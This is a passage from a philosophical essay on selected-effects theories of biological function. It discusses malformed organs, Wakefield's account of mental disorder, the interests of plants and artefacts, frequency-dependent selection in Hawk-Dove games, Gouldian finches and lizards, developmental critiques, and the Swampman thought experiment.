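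A heart malformed from birth is a harder case, because it never had the capacity to pump well. The best reply is that an organ belongs to its type because of its descent, not because of what it can do. Ancestral hearts had to pump well, or selection would not have favoured them. The genes that built them still build hearts, and sometimes these are malformed, but they are hearts all the same. Similarly, a novel may sell well because readers can follow the plot, but a copy with its pages bound in the wrong order is still a copy of that novel.

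Classifying coats by descent also gives sensible answers about the zebras. Suppose two striped zebras have a plain foal because of a new mutation. The foal's coat comes from a line of striped coats that selection favoured for deterring flies, so it has that function and fails to perform it. If a plain zebra has no striped ancestors, its coat never had that function. The type is therefore wider than the one Davies uses but doesn't include all coats. Oddly, this means a new variant can start out as a defective copy of an old one, even if it turns out to be an improvement.

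Two heart conditions show how this works for an organ that is malformed from birth. Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000, usually results from a mutation in the gene *TBX5*. It often leaves a hole in the wall between two chambers, so the heart pumps less efficiently. In hypoplastic left heart syndrome, the left side of the heart is too small to supply the body, and most babies with it die within weeks unless they are treated. Both kinds of heart grow from the same embryonic tissue as other hearts, largely through the same processes. By descent, both are hearts with the function of pumping blood, although one does it badly and the other can't do it adequately.

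To count as a heart by descent, an organ must come from ancestors with good hearts and, as Millikan requires, develop in roughly the way earlier hearts did. Ancestry alone isn't enough, because a baby's lungs come from those ancestors too. We can't use the organ's ability to pump to decide whether its development was similar enough, or Davies's objection would return.

A body part can develop in much the usual way and still be unable to perform its function. Some ovarian tumours contain well-formed teeth, which grow much as other teeth do. Such a tooth has the function of chewing because of its descent, though it will never touch food. Like the colouring of Kingsbury's dark moth on a pale tree, the tooth has a function but is in the wrong place to perform it.

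We can't use descent to classify an organ as malfunctioning if the organ never forms. About one baby in a thousand has only one kidney, so there is no second kidney to malfunction. A selected-effects theorist has to say instead that the mechanisms that build kidneys have failed to perform their function.

### A standard without a value

In his book, Davies also challenges selected-effects theorists to say what kind of norm a history of selection could create. Even if a malformed heart descends from hearts that pumped, it isn't obvious why this one *ought* to pump.

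Garson avoids this problem because he uses "normative" in a value-free sense, which only requires that the heart have a function it can't perform. If a mutation prevents a malaria parasite from entering red blood cells, the parasite is malfunctioning, but this is good for the patient and gives nobody a reason to repair the parasite.

Even this weak norm is useful to biologists. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, describes Neander's argument that physiologists need it. Human bodies vary enormously, and nobody can study each one, so physiologists describe a body in which every part can perform its proper function. Describing an average body instead would not always work. If an infection blinded nearly everyone, the average eye would be blind, but physiologists would still want to describe eyes as organs for seeing.

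Davies could accept that this ideal body is useful and still deny that blind eyes are failing at anything. But Davies would have little to deny if "failing" means only that the eyes can't see and that they descend from eyes that selection favoured for seeing. The disagreement is more serious for anyone who wants to use natural selection to show how things ought to be, and Garson's definition doesn't help them do that.

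### Wakefield on mental disorder

Doctors have to care about value, because people go to them to avoid or relieve harm. In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of psychiatry and social work, proposed that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction. On his account, a person has a disorder if and only if

(a) some mechanism in the person fails to perform a function for which natural selection favoured it, and

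(b) the resulting condition harms the person, by the standards of the person's culture.

Wakefield thinks (a) is a question of fact and values come in only with (b). He gives the example of someone with one bad kidney, who often suffers no harm because the other kidney does enough. The bad kidney is dysfunctional, but on his account the person has no disorder. Surgeons also take healthy kidneys from living donors without thinking they have given the donors a disorder.

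There can also be harm without dysfunction. If one woman cannot read because she never went to school and another cannot because of brain damage, they may be equally harmed, but only the second has a disorder. Selection never favoured any part of the brain for reading, so her disorder must be a failure of some older mechanism that reading depends on, such as one for recognising shapes or the sounds of speech.

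The dysfunction requirement matters most when a society's values are bad. The doctor who invented drapetomania, a supposed disease that made slaves run away, lived among people who thought it harmful for slaves to do so. His diagnosis therefore met condition (b), which depends on the culture's standards. But there was no reason to think that any mechanism in the runaways had failed, so condition (a) should have ruled the diagnosis out.

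But (a) depends on facts about selection that are often very hard to discover. Some researchers have suggested that low mood evolved because it made our ancestors give up hopeless projects. If this is true of some severe depressions, and the mechanism is working as it did in our ancestors, then on Wakefield's account these depressions are not disorders, however much misery they cause. A doctor might reasonably want to treat them anyway. What a mechanism was selected for doesn't settle whether its effects are good for the person who has it.

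### The good of a tree

Some philosophers think selection can determine what is good for a living thing, even one that feels nothing. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, notes that people often say things like "it would be good for the ficus to get more sunlight", and apparently mean it literally. Sunlight can be in a ficus's interest even though the ficus doesn't care about it.

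In the 1980s and 1990s, several biocentrists, philosophers who hold that every living thing matters morally, tried to explain what a living thing's interests consist in. They wanted an account on which plants have interests but rocks and cars don't. Breaking a rock in half does not seem to make it worse off. Stepping on a plant can stop its vascular system from carrying water and sugars, the function for which selection favoured that system. The biocentrists could therefore say that helping a plant's parts perform their selected functions is good for the plant, and preventing them is bad for it. This account didn't require plants to have feelings or depend on what people want from plants.

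According to Moosavi in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, the philosopher John Basl has developed this idea most fully. Basl defines the ends of a non-sentient organism as the effects that selection between individual organisms favoured in its ancestors. Something is good for the organism if and only if it promotes one of those ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. Basl speaks of ends to avoid having to defend a particular theory of functions.

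### From plants to wheelbarrows

In 2013 Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that the same reasoning gives interests to artefacts. They were thinking about synthetic biology, in which people design and build organisms. Suppose engineers build a plant exactly like one that evolved. If only natural selection can give a plant interests, then stepping on the evolved plant harms it but stepping on the built one does not. McShane reports that many theorists find this hard to believe.

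Basl and Sandler conclude that a designer's choices can ground interests as well as natural selection can. But designers also choose the parts of ordinary tools for what they do. A wheelbarrow has two handles because somebody wanted people to be able to lift and steer it. Their argument about artefacts goes roughly as follows:

1. The parts of an artefact are there because someone selected them for what they do.
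2. If a thing's parts have a history of selection, the thing is directed towards ends.
3. If a thing is directed towards ends, it has a good of its own.
4. So artefacts have a good of their own.

Premise 1 uses "selected" in a broad sense, closer to Wright's analysis than to Millikan's, because the first wheelbarrow need not descend from anything. A biocentrist could insist on the narrower sense, but would then have to say that the engineers' plant has no interests.

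Basl accepts that rust really is bad for a wheelbarrow, but thinks this doesn't matter morally. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies, and he thinks she has no obligation to spare them. Moosavi replies that this judgement doesn't support his view in particular, since she would also have no obligation if machines had no interests at all. Basl's position also gives biocentrists little support, because he thinks interests of this kind, including those of trees, generally don't matter morally.

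Others look for a difference between organisms and artefacts. The biocentrist Paul Taylor held that a machine's goals derive from ours, while a living thing's goals are its own. Basl and Sandler answer that a thing's goal can come from someone else and still be its own. People breed sheep for their own use, but breaking a sheep's legs is bad for the sheep, regardless of how it affects the wool. Similarly, if parents influence a child to become a musician, the ambition is still the child's.

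Moosavi agrees with Taylor, but thinks the relevant difference is who benefits, not where the ends came from. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, partly because people find that useful. Without any connection to human ends, a car would still have the same abilities, but there would be nothing it was supposed to do. But a lion's heart would still be for pumping blood if there were no people. Moosavi concludes that something must benefit from the heart's pumping, and that it must be the lion.

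Her argument requires a theory on which something has a function only if performing that function is good for someone or something. She admits that this is controversial and that the worry about circularity is "not entirely off base". Selected-effects theorists can't use her solution without giving up the attempt to explain functions by history alone.

They can instead deny that selected functions ground interests. Moosavi herself gives a good reason for this, which is that an end need not benefit the thing that has it. Eyes are for seeing, but seeing benefits the animal, not the eyes. McShane adds that performing a selected function can be bad for the whole organism. She imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate, where selection favoured pores that release a lot of water because this kept the plant cool. If the climate becomes cool and dry, the pores' function is still to release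 a lot of water, but doing so may now dry the plant out.

Basl could reply that the plant's interest is in surviving and reproducing, and that releasing water was only a means to those ends. This helps with the pores, but not with cases where an effect was always harmful.

### A gene that harms its carrier

The segregation distorter is one such case. Because this fruit-fly gene disables sperm that lack it, at least 95 per cent of a carrier's working sperm have it, and it can spread even if this costs him a large share of his offspring. Suppose the cost is a share *c*, and that females carry the gene without harm. While the distorter is rare, it spreads as long as

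0.95 × (1 − *c*) > 0.5

because an ordinary gene would reach half of a normal male's offspring. The distorter can therefore cost its carrier up to about 47 per cent of his offspring and still become more common.

If every effect that selection favoured were good for the organism, having his sperm disabled would be good for the fly. Basl's definition avoids this by counting only selection among individual organisms, and the distorter spreads despite that kind of selection. But Moosavi sees no reason why Basl's account should treat other things with a history of selection differently from organisms. Selection among genes favoured the distorter for disabling sperm, so the gene would have this as an end, and repairing the fly's sperm would be bad for the gene. Basl might accept this conclusion, as he accepts that rust is bad for wheelbarrows, but it is much less attractive to a biocentrist who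 set out to explain why acid rain is bad for maples.

The distorter also raises a problem for Moosavi's argument. She reasons that if nothing outside an organism benefits from the functions of its parts, the organism itself must benefit. But something inside the organism, such as a gene, might benefit instead. She could reply that a gene can't benefit, in which case disabling sperm is not a function at all. That reply fits the way biologists talk, according to Godfrey-Smith, but it requires us to know already which things can benefit. Moosavi accepts that her argument can't establish this independently.

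Counting only selection among organisms doesn't remove every conflict either. Soybean plants decline and die after filling their seeds, and removing the pods as they form delays the decline. Selection among individual plants favoured filling the seeds, because plants that did so left more descendants. It also favoured roots and leaves, because they kept plants alive long enough to fill their seeds. On Basl's definition, removing the pods frustrates one of the plant's ends and promotes another, and we can't tell from the history of selection whether the plant is better off.

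## Does a function explain why the trait exists?

A history of selection is supposed to explain why soybean plants have pods, though it may not show whether a plant is better off without them. Selected-effects theorists count this among the main attractions of their theory. Neander, for instance, wrote that koalas seem to have pouches because pouches are for protecting the young. She could have meant only that protecting the young is part of the reason, or that it is the main reason, the one a biologist should give if they can give only one. Critics have attacked both claims, but their arguments work much better against the second.

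### Wings that fly and wings that fly better

In his 2002 essay *Neo-Teleology*, Cummins argues that traits do not usually exist because of their functions. He points out that the variants competing under selection normally have the same function. The birds that lost out to the ancestors of today's sparrows also had wings for flying, and they flew with them, only less well. So having wings for flying can't explain why the sparrows' ancestors won.

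The same thing could happen with zebras. Suppose every zebra is already striped, and narrow stripes keep away 60 per cent of flies while broad stripes keep away 40 per cent. Narrow stripes will spread. But both patterns deter flies, so the fact that stripes deter flies does not explain why narrow stripes replaced broad ones.

Cummins accepts that a trait may spread because it does something none of its rivals do at all. But he thinks this is rare, and that the trait that spreads in such cases is usually a crude forerunner of the organ we want to explain.

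Selected-effects theorists can reply that narrow stripes spread because they kept away *more* flies. Christie and colleagues, who set out a standard version of the theory to criticise it, include this comparison in their definition. Ancestors with the trait must have been more likely to produce the effect than ancestors with a rival trait. The comparison explains why zebras have narrow stripes rather than broad ones. To explain why they have stripes at all, we have to go back to when striped zebras competed with plain ones. There may have been no such time for wings. If animals with feathered arms came to stay in the air only gradually, flyers may never have competed with otherwise similar animals that could not fly.

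Cummins's argument also fits badly with much of the selection that keeps organs working. Mutations keep producing hearts that can't supply the body, and selection removes them. Here selection is between hearts that pump well enough and hearts that don't, rather than between good pumps and slightly better ones. Even so, a malformed heart also has the function of pumping, so whether selection removes a heart still depends on how well it performs that function, not on whether it has it.

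For this reason, it is misleading to say that a function explains a trait, as if the function were another cause. Shea (2022) argues in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* that if producing some outcome explains why a trait is still there, the trait thereby has a function. "Zebras have stripes because stripes are for deterring flies" is then shorthand for a claim about what earlier stripes did. Dewey adds in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* that this claim could be true even if the selected-effects theory were false, since stripes would be just as common, and for the same reason, if "function" meant something else.

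### Sober's classroom

Even if flying well explains why sparrows in general have good wings, it might not explain why one particular sparrow has them. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can. She learned to read from her parents or teachers, and would read just as well if the school had never tested her.

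Sober thinks natural selection is like the test. It explains why a population consists of good flyers, but not why an individual bird is one. The bird flies well because it inherited certain genes from its parents and developed normally.

One might object that selection helped determine who the bird's ancestors were, whereas the test had no effect on who the children's parents were. But if worse flyers had survived, they would have had different offspring. Many philosophers think that nobody could have had different parents, and the same is presumably true of sparrows. If so, selection in earlier generations could only affect whether this sparrow existed, not whether it had good wings or bad ones.

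Neander replied in a series of papers that began in 1988. She argued that Sober's classroom example leaves out the most important feature of selection, its repetition. A complex trait needs many mutations, and selection on the earlier ones makes it much more likely that the later ones will occur in organisms that already carry them.

For example, suppose a trait needs two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. The population has 10,000 births per generation. If only one animal in each generation carries the first mutation, an animal with both should take about a million generations to appear. If selection has spread the first mutation to every animal, it should take about 100 generations. Selection made the combination 10,000 times as likely to arise in each generation, even though the second mutation was no more frequent. Selection therefore helps to explain how the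 complex trait arose as well as how it later spread.

This is a good argument, but Sober can still keep his main claim, as he did in his 1995 reply. The combination was likely to turn up somewhere in the population, but mutation and inheritance still explain why it turned up in this animal. Neander seems right about how complex traits arise, and Sober may be right about why an individual has one.

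The dispute matters because the standard definitions don't all explain the same thing. Griffiths's definition concerns the proportion of a population that has a trait, so Sober's view doesn't conflict with it. Under Millikan's, a particular item exists because of what its ancestors did. Sober could accept one version of this, since a woman and her heart exist partly because her ancestors' hearts pumped. But that would be true even if those hearts had never competed with a variant, so the explanation doesn't involve selection. It is the kind of explanation that Buller's weak theory gives.

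### Flies that change their tastes

Christie and colleagues attack the theory on the ground where Sober thinks selection does explain things, the make-up of populations. They argue that selected effects explain how common a trait is only in unusually simple cases. On the version of the theory they set out, a trait has the function of doing F if and only if

(a) the trait had rivals in some ancestral populations,

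(b) having it made some ancestors more likely to do F than those with a rival trait,

(c) doing F caused some of these ancestors to leave more offspring than they would have left with a rival trait, and

(d) the resulting selection has influenced how common the trait is now.

These conditions cover only the occasions when the trait helped. That isn't a problem if the trait always helps. For example, if biting flies always prefer plain coats, "stripes reduce bites" is a fair summary of how stripes spread.

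In a second version of the story, the flies evolve too. Each fly specialises in one kind of coat, and selection favours flies that specialise in whichever kind is common. Stripes reduce bites because most of the animals the flies feed on are plain. If stripes became the common pattern, flies would evolve to prefer them, and stripes would increase bites.

If zebras were the flies' only food and the two species evolved at similar speeds, stripes might repeatedly become common and then rare, with the flies' preferences lagging behind. Stripes would increase bites about half the time. Under the conditions, reducing bites would still be the function of stripes, just as it was when the flies never changed. Christie and colleagues use this example to show that two very different histories can give a trait the same function, so we can't infer from the function which history took place. They do not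 claim that real zebras evolved this way.

### Hawks, Doves and finches

A population can also change its own conditions without the influence of another species. Griffiths's example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which animals meet in pairs to compete for a prize, and two Doves share it. Suppose the prize adds 2 units of fitness and losing a fight subtracts 4. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so they average −1.

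| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population are Hawks and animals meet at random, the averages are

Hawk: 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Dove: 1 − p

When a tenth of the animals are Hawks, Hawks average 1.7 and Doves 0.9, so Hawks spread. When nine-tenths are Hawks, they average −0.7 and Doves 0.1, so Hawks decline. Both average 0.5 when half are Hawks, so selection brings the population to that mix and keeps it there. This benefits none of the animals, since they would average 1 if all were Doves.

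By the four conditions, the function of fighting is to win contests. But that function doesn't explain why half the animals are Hawks. If losing a fight lowered an animal's payoff by 8, Hawks would settle at a quarter of the population, and if it lowered the payoff by only 1, they would take over. Fighting would have the same function in each case. Hawks settle at half because they do worse as they become more common, until they do no better than Doves.

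The Gouldian finch of northern Australia is a similar, real case. Red-headed finches have higher levels of testosterone and stress hormones, and they drive black-headed finches away from nesting holes. When there are many red-heads, they spend much of their time and energy fighting one another and look after their young less well. Black-heads fight less and raise more successful broods. In the wild there are about three black-heads for every red-head.

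The function of the red-heads' high hormone levels turns out to be defeating rivals for nesting holes. According to Christie and colleagues, this doesn't explain why red-heads make up a quarter of the population or why both red-heads and black-heads persist. It doesn't even explain very well why there are any red-heads. In models that Hanna Kokko and her colleagues published in 2014, red-heads can take over nests from black-heads but can't maintain their numbers without them, so a population that lost its black-heads would collapse.

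Christie and colleagues also imagine red-heads settling new territory, where a few black-heads later join them. The share of red-heads falls from 100 per cent to its stable level, and red-heads do worse on average than black-heads throughout the decline. Christie and colleagues conclude that condition (c) fails and that the red-heads' aggression has no function. This does not clearly follow from their own wording, which requires only that *some* ancestors benefited. A red-head that took a nest from a black-head did benefit, and without such victories red-heads would have declined further.

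Griffiths, one of the five authors, had said in 1993 that his declining Doves did gain a function. His definition allowed this because it required only that a full explanation of the trait mention the function. The 2022 paper in effect says that this requirement was too weak, since a fact can belong in a full explanation and still be a very poor explanation on its own.

### Seeds that wait

Christie and colleagues think that Millikan's notion of Normal conditions makes the problem worse. Those conditions include only the circumstances in which a trait did its job in the way that explains its survival. But whether a trait spreads depends on how it does in all the circumstances it meets, including those in which it fails.

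Their example is bet-hedging, in which organisms give up some success in good times to avoid disaster in bad ones. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. An ordinary plant multiplies by 1 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, so its average is 0.75. A cautious plant multiplies by 0.71 every year. Its average is lower, but growth compounds, so we multiply the yearly figures to compare the plants over time. Over one good and one bad year, the ordinary plant multiplies by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the cautious one by 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.504. After ten good and ten bad years, the cautious plant is about 8 per cent ahead.

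Some annual plants produce seeds that don't all sprout in the same year. If every seed sprouted next spring, a drought could kill them all. If half wait another year, that half survives the drought. Explaining this strategy requires both good years and droughts, because waiting would be wasteful if every year were good and useless if every year were dry.

Kingsbury replies that we should ask about the strategy, not individual seeds. The function of a seed is to sprout, and the Normal conditions for that are warmth and moisture. The function of spreading the seeds over several years is to keep the plant reproducing in unpredictable weather, and the Normal condition for this is weather that varies from year to year. This seems to be the right answer. It covers both kinds of year, and Millikan's definition allows Normal conditions to consist of a pattern of change. But the answer doesn't help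 with Hawks, because a Hawk that meets another Hawk is worse off for being a Hawk.

### Why signals are a hard case

Millikan, Neander and Shea want functions to explain what signals and mental states are about. Christie and colleagues argue that the theory is weakest here. An alarm call is useless if nobody responds to it, and responding is useless if the calls are unrelated to danger. Callers and listeners are part of each other's environment, so the success of each depends on how common the other is.

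In computer simulations of such systems, whether reliable signalling evolves often depends on the starting mix of behaviours. When callers and listeners have different interests, the mix may never stabilise, and each behaviour may be useful at some times and harmful at others.

A selected effect explains a signal best when either the sender or the receiver stays the same while the other adapts to it. The flowers of the orchid *Ophrys speculum* look and smell like the females of a particular wasp species, and the males try to mate with them. The wasps' mating habits hardly change in response, so "it attracts male wasps" is a good explanation of the flower. But the flower is deceiving the wasps, and a theory of communication should not have to treat deception as the standard case.

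Okasha (2022) is less pessimistic in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*. In the simplest model there are two states of the world, two signals and two responses, and sender and receiver both gain when the response suits the state. If the two states are equally likely, reliable signalling always evolves. Once it has, neither side can do better by changing, and we can say what each signal is for. With three or more states, the population sometimes gets stuck using one signal for two of them. Okasha thinks that in most cases where reliable signalling doesn't evolve, the signals intuitively mean nothing, so a theory of meaning has nothing to explain.

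Shea adds that the objection may not apply to signals inside a single animal, which matter most for theories of the mind. These signals may have evolved more straightforwardly than signals between animals.

### Part of the explanation or the main part

In *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*, Matthewson and Lean introduce eight commentaries on the paper. Several commentators say that it attacks a claim nobody needs to make, because having a selected effect was only ever part of the explanation of a trait.

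Kingsbury also accuses Christie and colleagues of changing the question. She says Millikan and Neander assign functions to the traits of individuals and don't try to explain how common those traits are. A particular finch is aggressive partly because its ancestors won nesting holes by being aggressive, and that explanation doesn't depend on the proportion of finches that are aggressive.

This reply is open to doubt because it relies on the kind of explanation that Sober says selection can't give. Kingsbury mentions Sober's dispute with Neander only in a footnote. She might say that the ancestors' victories explain why the finch exists at all, but that explanation is about its ancestors' success, not about selection between aggressive and peaceful finches. Griffiths also can't use this reply, because his definition is about populations.

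Okasha answers the objection without changing the question. He accepts that the function of the finches' aggression doesn't explain everything about how common it is, but says we could not understand why it is there without mentioning what it does. He sees no difference in kind here between the finches and the simplest cases of selection, where a full explanation also has to include the genes involved and the alternatives that were available.

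The Hawk-Dove numbers support him. Suppose Hawks still fought one another but only shared the prize with Doves. Doves would average 1 whatever the mixture, and Hawks would average 1 − 2p, which is always less, so Hawks would die out. The Hawks' function, winning against Doves, is therefore quite a good explanation of why there are any Hawks. It is a bad explanation of why they make up half the population, because their losses from fighting each other are what keep them from becoming more common.

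Christie and colleagues anticipate the retreat to partial explanation and think it gives up too much. Selected-effects theorists had claimed that their functions, unlike everyone else's, explain why traits exist. But almost any useful effect partly explains why a trait exists. What a heart does now to keep a body alive helps explain why the heart is still there, and so do the heart sounds that have led doctors to save patients.

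This is a serious objection to anyone who recommends the theory because it alone explains traits. Okasha doesn't think this was ever its main attraction. He values the theory because it makes claims about function objectively true or false, without appealing to a designer or to what is good for the organism. For claims about function to be objective, it is enough that someone who knew the whole history of a species could work out what its traits are for. We don't need to work out the history from the functions, so it doesn't matter that several different histories would give fighting the same function.

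Dewey thinks something is still missing. In the changing environment of the second zebra story, stripes sometimes reduce bites and sometimes increase them, and both effects matter equally to how common stripes are. She asks what justifies picking out the helpful effect. Kingsbury says that if we want to know what a trait is for, it makes sense to look at the occasions when it was useful. But this assumes that traits are for something, and that idea was supposed to be justified by its role in explaining traits.

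Theories of representation offer a better reason to single out helpful effects. Shea explains when a signal is correct by the conditions in which acting on it led to success. Suppose some state in a red-headed finch's brain makes it attack the bird at a nesting hole. Such attacks succeeded when the other bird was one that would give way. To find out what the state represents, we need to look at the successful attacks and what made them succeed. Attacks that ended in harmful fights help explain why red-heads are not more common, but not what a successful attacker got right. Dewey accepts that this might justify singling out some helpful effects, but points out that zebra stripes don't represent anything. If she is right, there may be a good reason to focus on selected effects in a theory of meaning, even when biologists explaining a trait have no special reason to.

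### Lizards that go round in circles

Okasha raises two problems of his own. One is that what an animal inherits may not be the trait that has the function. In another version of the Hawk-Dove game, every animal inherits a tendency to fight half the time. An animal that fights today might have only ancestors that happened never to fight. Young water fleas of some species grow small teeth on their necks if they detect chemicals from a predator, and the teeth protect them from being eaten. A water flea might grow neck-teeth even if none of its direct ancestors did. Under the usual definitions, its neck-teeth would then have no function. He suggests changing the definitions slightly to consider what the trait did anywhere in the ancestral population, not only in the individual's own line.

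The other problem is more serious. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three kinds. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and take territory from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings in the territories of orange males. Blue males do better than yellow ones. Each kind therefore spreads when the kind it beats is common. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the three kinds rise and fall in turn and that none takes over.

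The selected-effects theory gives all three strategies functions, because each has sometimes spread through something it did. Okasha thinks this is wrong. At any time, most males are using a strategy that another would beat, so natural selection isn't making the lizards well adapted. If a strategy had to be useful now to have a function, it would repeatedly gain and lose that function as the population cycled.

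Shea disagrees. Orange males have repeatedly beaten blue ones, and there would be no orange males today without those victories. That could be enough for a function, even though orange males also keep losing to yellow ones. His view fits the modest claim about explanation well. Taking territory from blue males explains why the orange strategy has never disappeared, though it is not the main reason for orange's current numbers when orange is declining. Okasha's view fits better if functions belong only to well-adapted traits, but selected-effects theorists need not accept that restriction. They already say that a trait can keep its function while circumstances prevent it from doing any good.

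### What development contributes

All of these arguments assume that selection has variants to work on. Variants come from the way organisms develop, and Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, argues that selected-effects theorists have neglected this. He criticises a view he calls externalism, on which mutation produces variants without regard to their usefulness and the environment then determines which of them last, so that the environment alone fits organisms to their surroundings. He argues that if selected-effects theorists accept externalism, they can't fully explain why traits exist or properly distinguish functions from accidents.

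Part of his case concerns how traits begin. Many organisms adjust their growth to their circumstances. When the plant *Polygonum cespitosum* invaded North America, the new conditions led to large changes in its form, physiology and reproduction, and the new variants spread quickly. If a plant grows in a new way because this suits its new surroundings, the new trait is not a lucky accident, even though selection has not yet acted on it.

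Millikan could say that the new form has a derived function, as a chameleon's skin does when it turns a shade no chameleon has turned before. This assumes that selection shaped the plant's ability to adjust. Rama resists treating such abilities as genetic programs produced by selection, because what genes do depends on the cells and organisms they are in. But selection can favour plants that adjust well even if the ability depends on much more than their genes.

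He also says that development helps to explain why traits last, since every generation has to build them again. This is true, but development often explains something different from what selection explains. Striped and plain coats both have to develop, so the fact that coats develop doesn't explain why zebras have striped coats rather than plain ones.

Development explains why a trait exists when it prevents the alternatives from arising. Some biologists think land vertebrates have kept to four limbs because their development allows little else, not because four is the best number. Other traits are by-products. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared these to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces that appear wherever a builder puts arches side by side, whether or not anyone wants them. Rama concludes that a trait may be neither selected nor accidental.

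A selected-effects theorist can agree that such traits have no selected function, since the theory doesn't require every trait to have one. But these cases limit what anyone can infer from a trait's usefulness. Having four limbs is very useful to a horse, but that usefulness might have almost nothing to do with why horses have four.

Rama would prefer a theory in which organisms' own activities give traits their functions, and selection follows. He sums this up as "no selection without function" and admits that the proposal needs more work. It would reverse the order in the selected-effects theory, where selection comes first. If a trait has a function before selection favours it, something other than selection must distinguish that function from a merely useful effect.

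His examples fit more easily with the view that development and function explain different features of an animal. The way vertebrates develop may explain why a bat has four limbs, while the advantages of flying explain why two of them are wings.

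## Accidental duplicates and theories that need no selection

On the selected-effects theory, a bat's wings are for flying because of what earlier wings did. If an exact duplicate of the bat formed by chance, it would fly just as well, but its wings would not be for flying, because they would not descend from any earlier wings. Many philosophers think this conclusion is wrong, and some conclude that a part's function depends on what it does now.

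The best-known accidental duplicate is Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference.

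Swampman's heart pumps blood, but it has no ancestors, so selection never favoured it for pumping. Pumping is therefore not its function on the selected-effects theory. Buller's weak theory has the same result, because it also requires earlier instances of the trait. If teleosemantic theories are right and functions come only from history, Swampman does not believe that there is milk in the fridge, even as he takes the milk out.

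Davidson denied that the replica had any thoughts, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He did not offer the case as an objection to anything. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), Millikan explains that Davidson was concerned that Swampman had learned nothing. In 1984 she had imagined a similar double and denied it thoughts mainly because it had no evolutionary history.

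### The objection and its premises

Other philosophers have used Swampman against theories like Millikan's. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Swampman could exist.
2. If he did, his heart would be for pumping blood and he would have thoughts.
3. The selected-effects theory implies that his heart would have no function, and teleosemantic theories based on it imply that he would have no thoughts.
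4. A correct theory of functions or thoughts must be right about possible creatures, not only actual ones.
5. So these theories are false.

Millikan denies (2). She thinks the dispute is about more than whether we choose to call what Swampman does "thinking", because a group of things is a proper subject for a science only if its members resemble each other for a reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs get their genes by copying and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Humans resemble each other for the same reason. Swampman resembles Davidson only because their molecules are arranged in the same way. Davidson therefore belongs to one kind with the rest of us and to another with Swampman, but no kind narrower than "physical object" includes both Swampman and us. We can infer from other humans that Swampman salivates only if we already know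 that he duplicates one of them.

This shows that psychologists could not treat Swampman as one more human subject, but it less clearly shows that he doesn't think. The lens in his eye bends light as ours do, and the laws of optics apply to it wherever it came from. Someone who defines a belief as whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour will likewise say that Swampman has beliefs, whatever his origin. Millikan replies that nothing empirical follows from such a definition until we specify what sort of hardware plays the part, and she thinks we can do that only by appeal to the history of our species.

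Her other argument concerns what Swampman's thoughts would be about. Suppose he seems to think of Davidson's wife, whom he has never met. The fact that he would greet her if they met doesn't show that his thought is about her, because he would also greet a lookalike, and he would walk past the wife if she were well disguised. To decide which of these possible meetings count, we have to separate normal conditions from abnormal ones, and Millikan argues that we can do this only by appealing to history. Davidson has the relevant history because he learned to recognise his wife in particular circumstances, while Swampman has learned nothing.

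This is the stronger argument, because anyone who accepts (2) ought to be able to say what Swampman is thinking of. But it shows at most that his thoughts aren't about anything definite in the world, so he might still be in pain when he stubs his toe.

Neander also denies (2). According to Millikan, she replied that biologists define species in a way that excludes Swampman from ours, and that philosophers should not change that definition. This implies that Swampman is not human, but it implies nothing about his heart or his thoughts unless scientists define those by descent too. Millikan asks why it should matter how biologists use the word.

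Papineau denies (4). In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, he says that the Swampman case is "not even the start of an objection". He treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, a claim about what beliefs have turned out to be, as water turned out to be H2O. Chemists don't test the claim that water is H2O by imagining other liquids that people might want to call water.

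Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, says that Millikan and Neander have also dismissed Swampman as fictitious. He argues that this doesn't work, because a similar objection needs only real organisms. The imaginary case also raises a question about real people, which teleosemanticists have to answer even if Swampman never exists. Davidson's belief about the milk presumably helps to explain why he opens the fridge. But the same arrangement of molecules makes Swampman open it without any history, so it isn't obvious what Davidson's history adds to the explanation.

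Millikan also raises a half-serious doubt about (1). Biologists tell her that large molecules such as haemoglobin can't form just by throwing the right parts together. Physics seems to allow the decay of Davidson's body to run in reverse, but then Swampman would be running backwards when he formed, and he would remember the movements he was about to make. But it would be surprising if the truth about functions depended on this.

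Swampman might not lack functions for long. On Garson's theory, he could start to acquire them as his brain kept some synapses and eliminated others. He would acquire fewer on Millikan's theory, because derived functions have to come from mechanisms that already have functions, and none of his do. But any words he picked up from his neighbours would be copies of theirs, so those words could have functions.

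*Swampman*, a post on the Brains blog, reports that the philosopher William Lycan suggested nobody should mention Swampman again, because some people find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts and functions, while others find it obvious that he doesn't.

### The first bearer of a useful mutation

A case that actually happens is harder to dismiss. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, gives the example of a mutation that allows a bacterium to digest a new type of sugar. This helps the bacterium to survive straight away, so the new ability seems to have a function before selection has had a chance to favour it.

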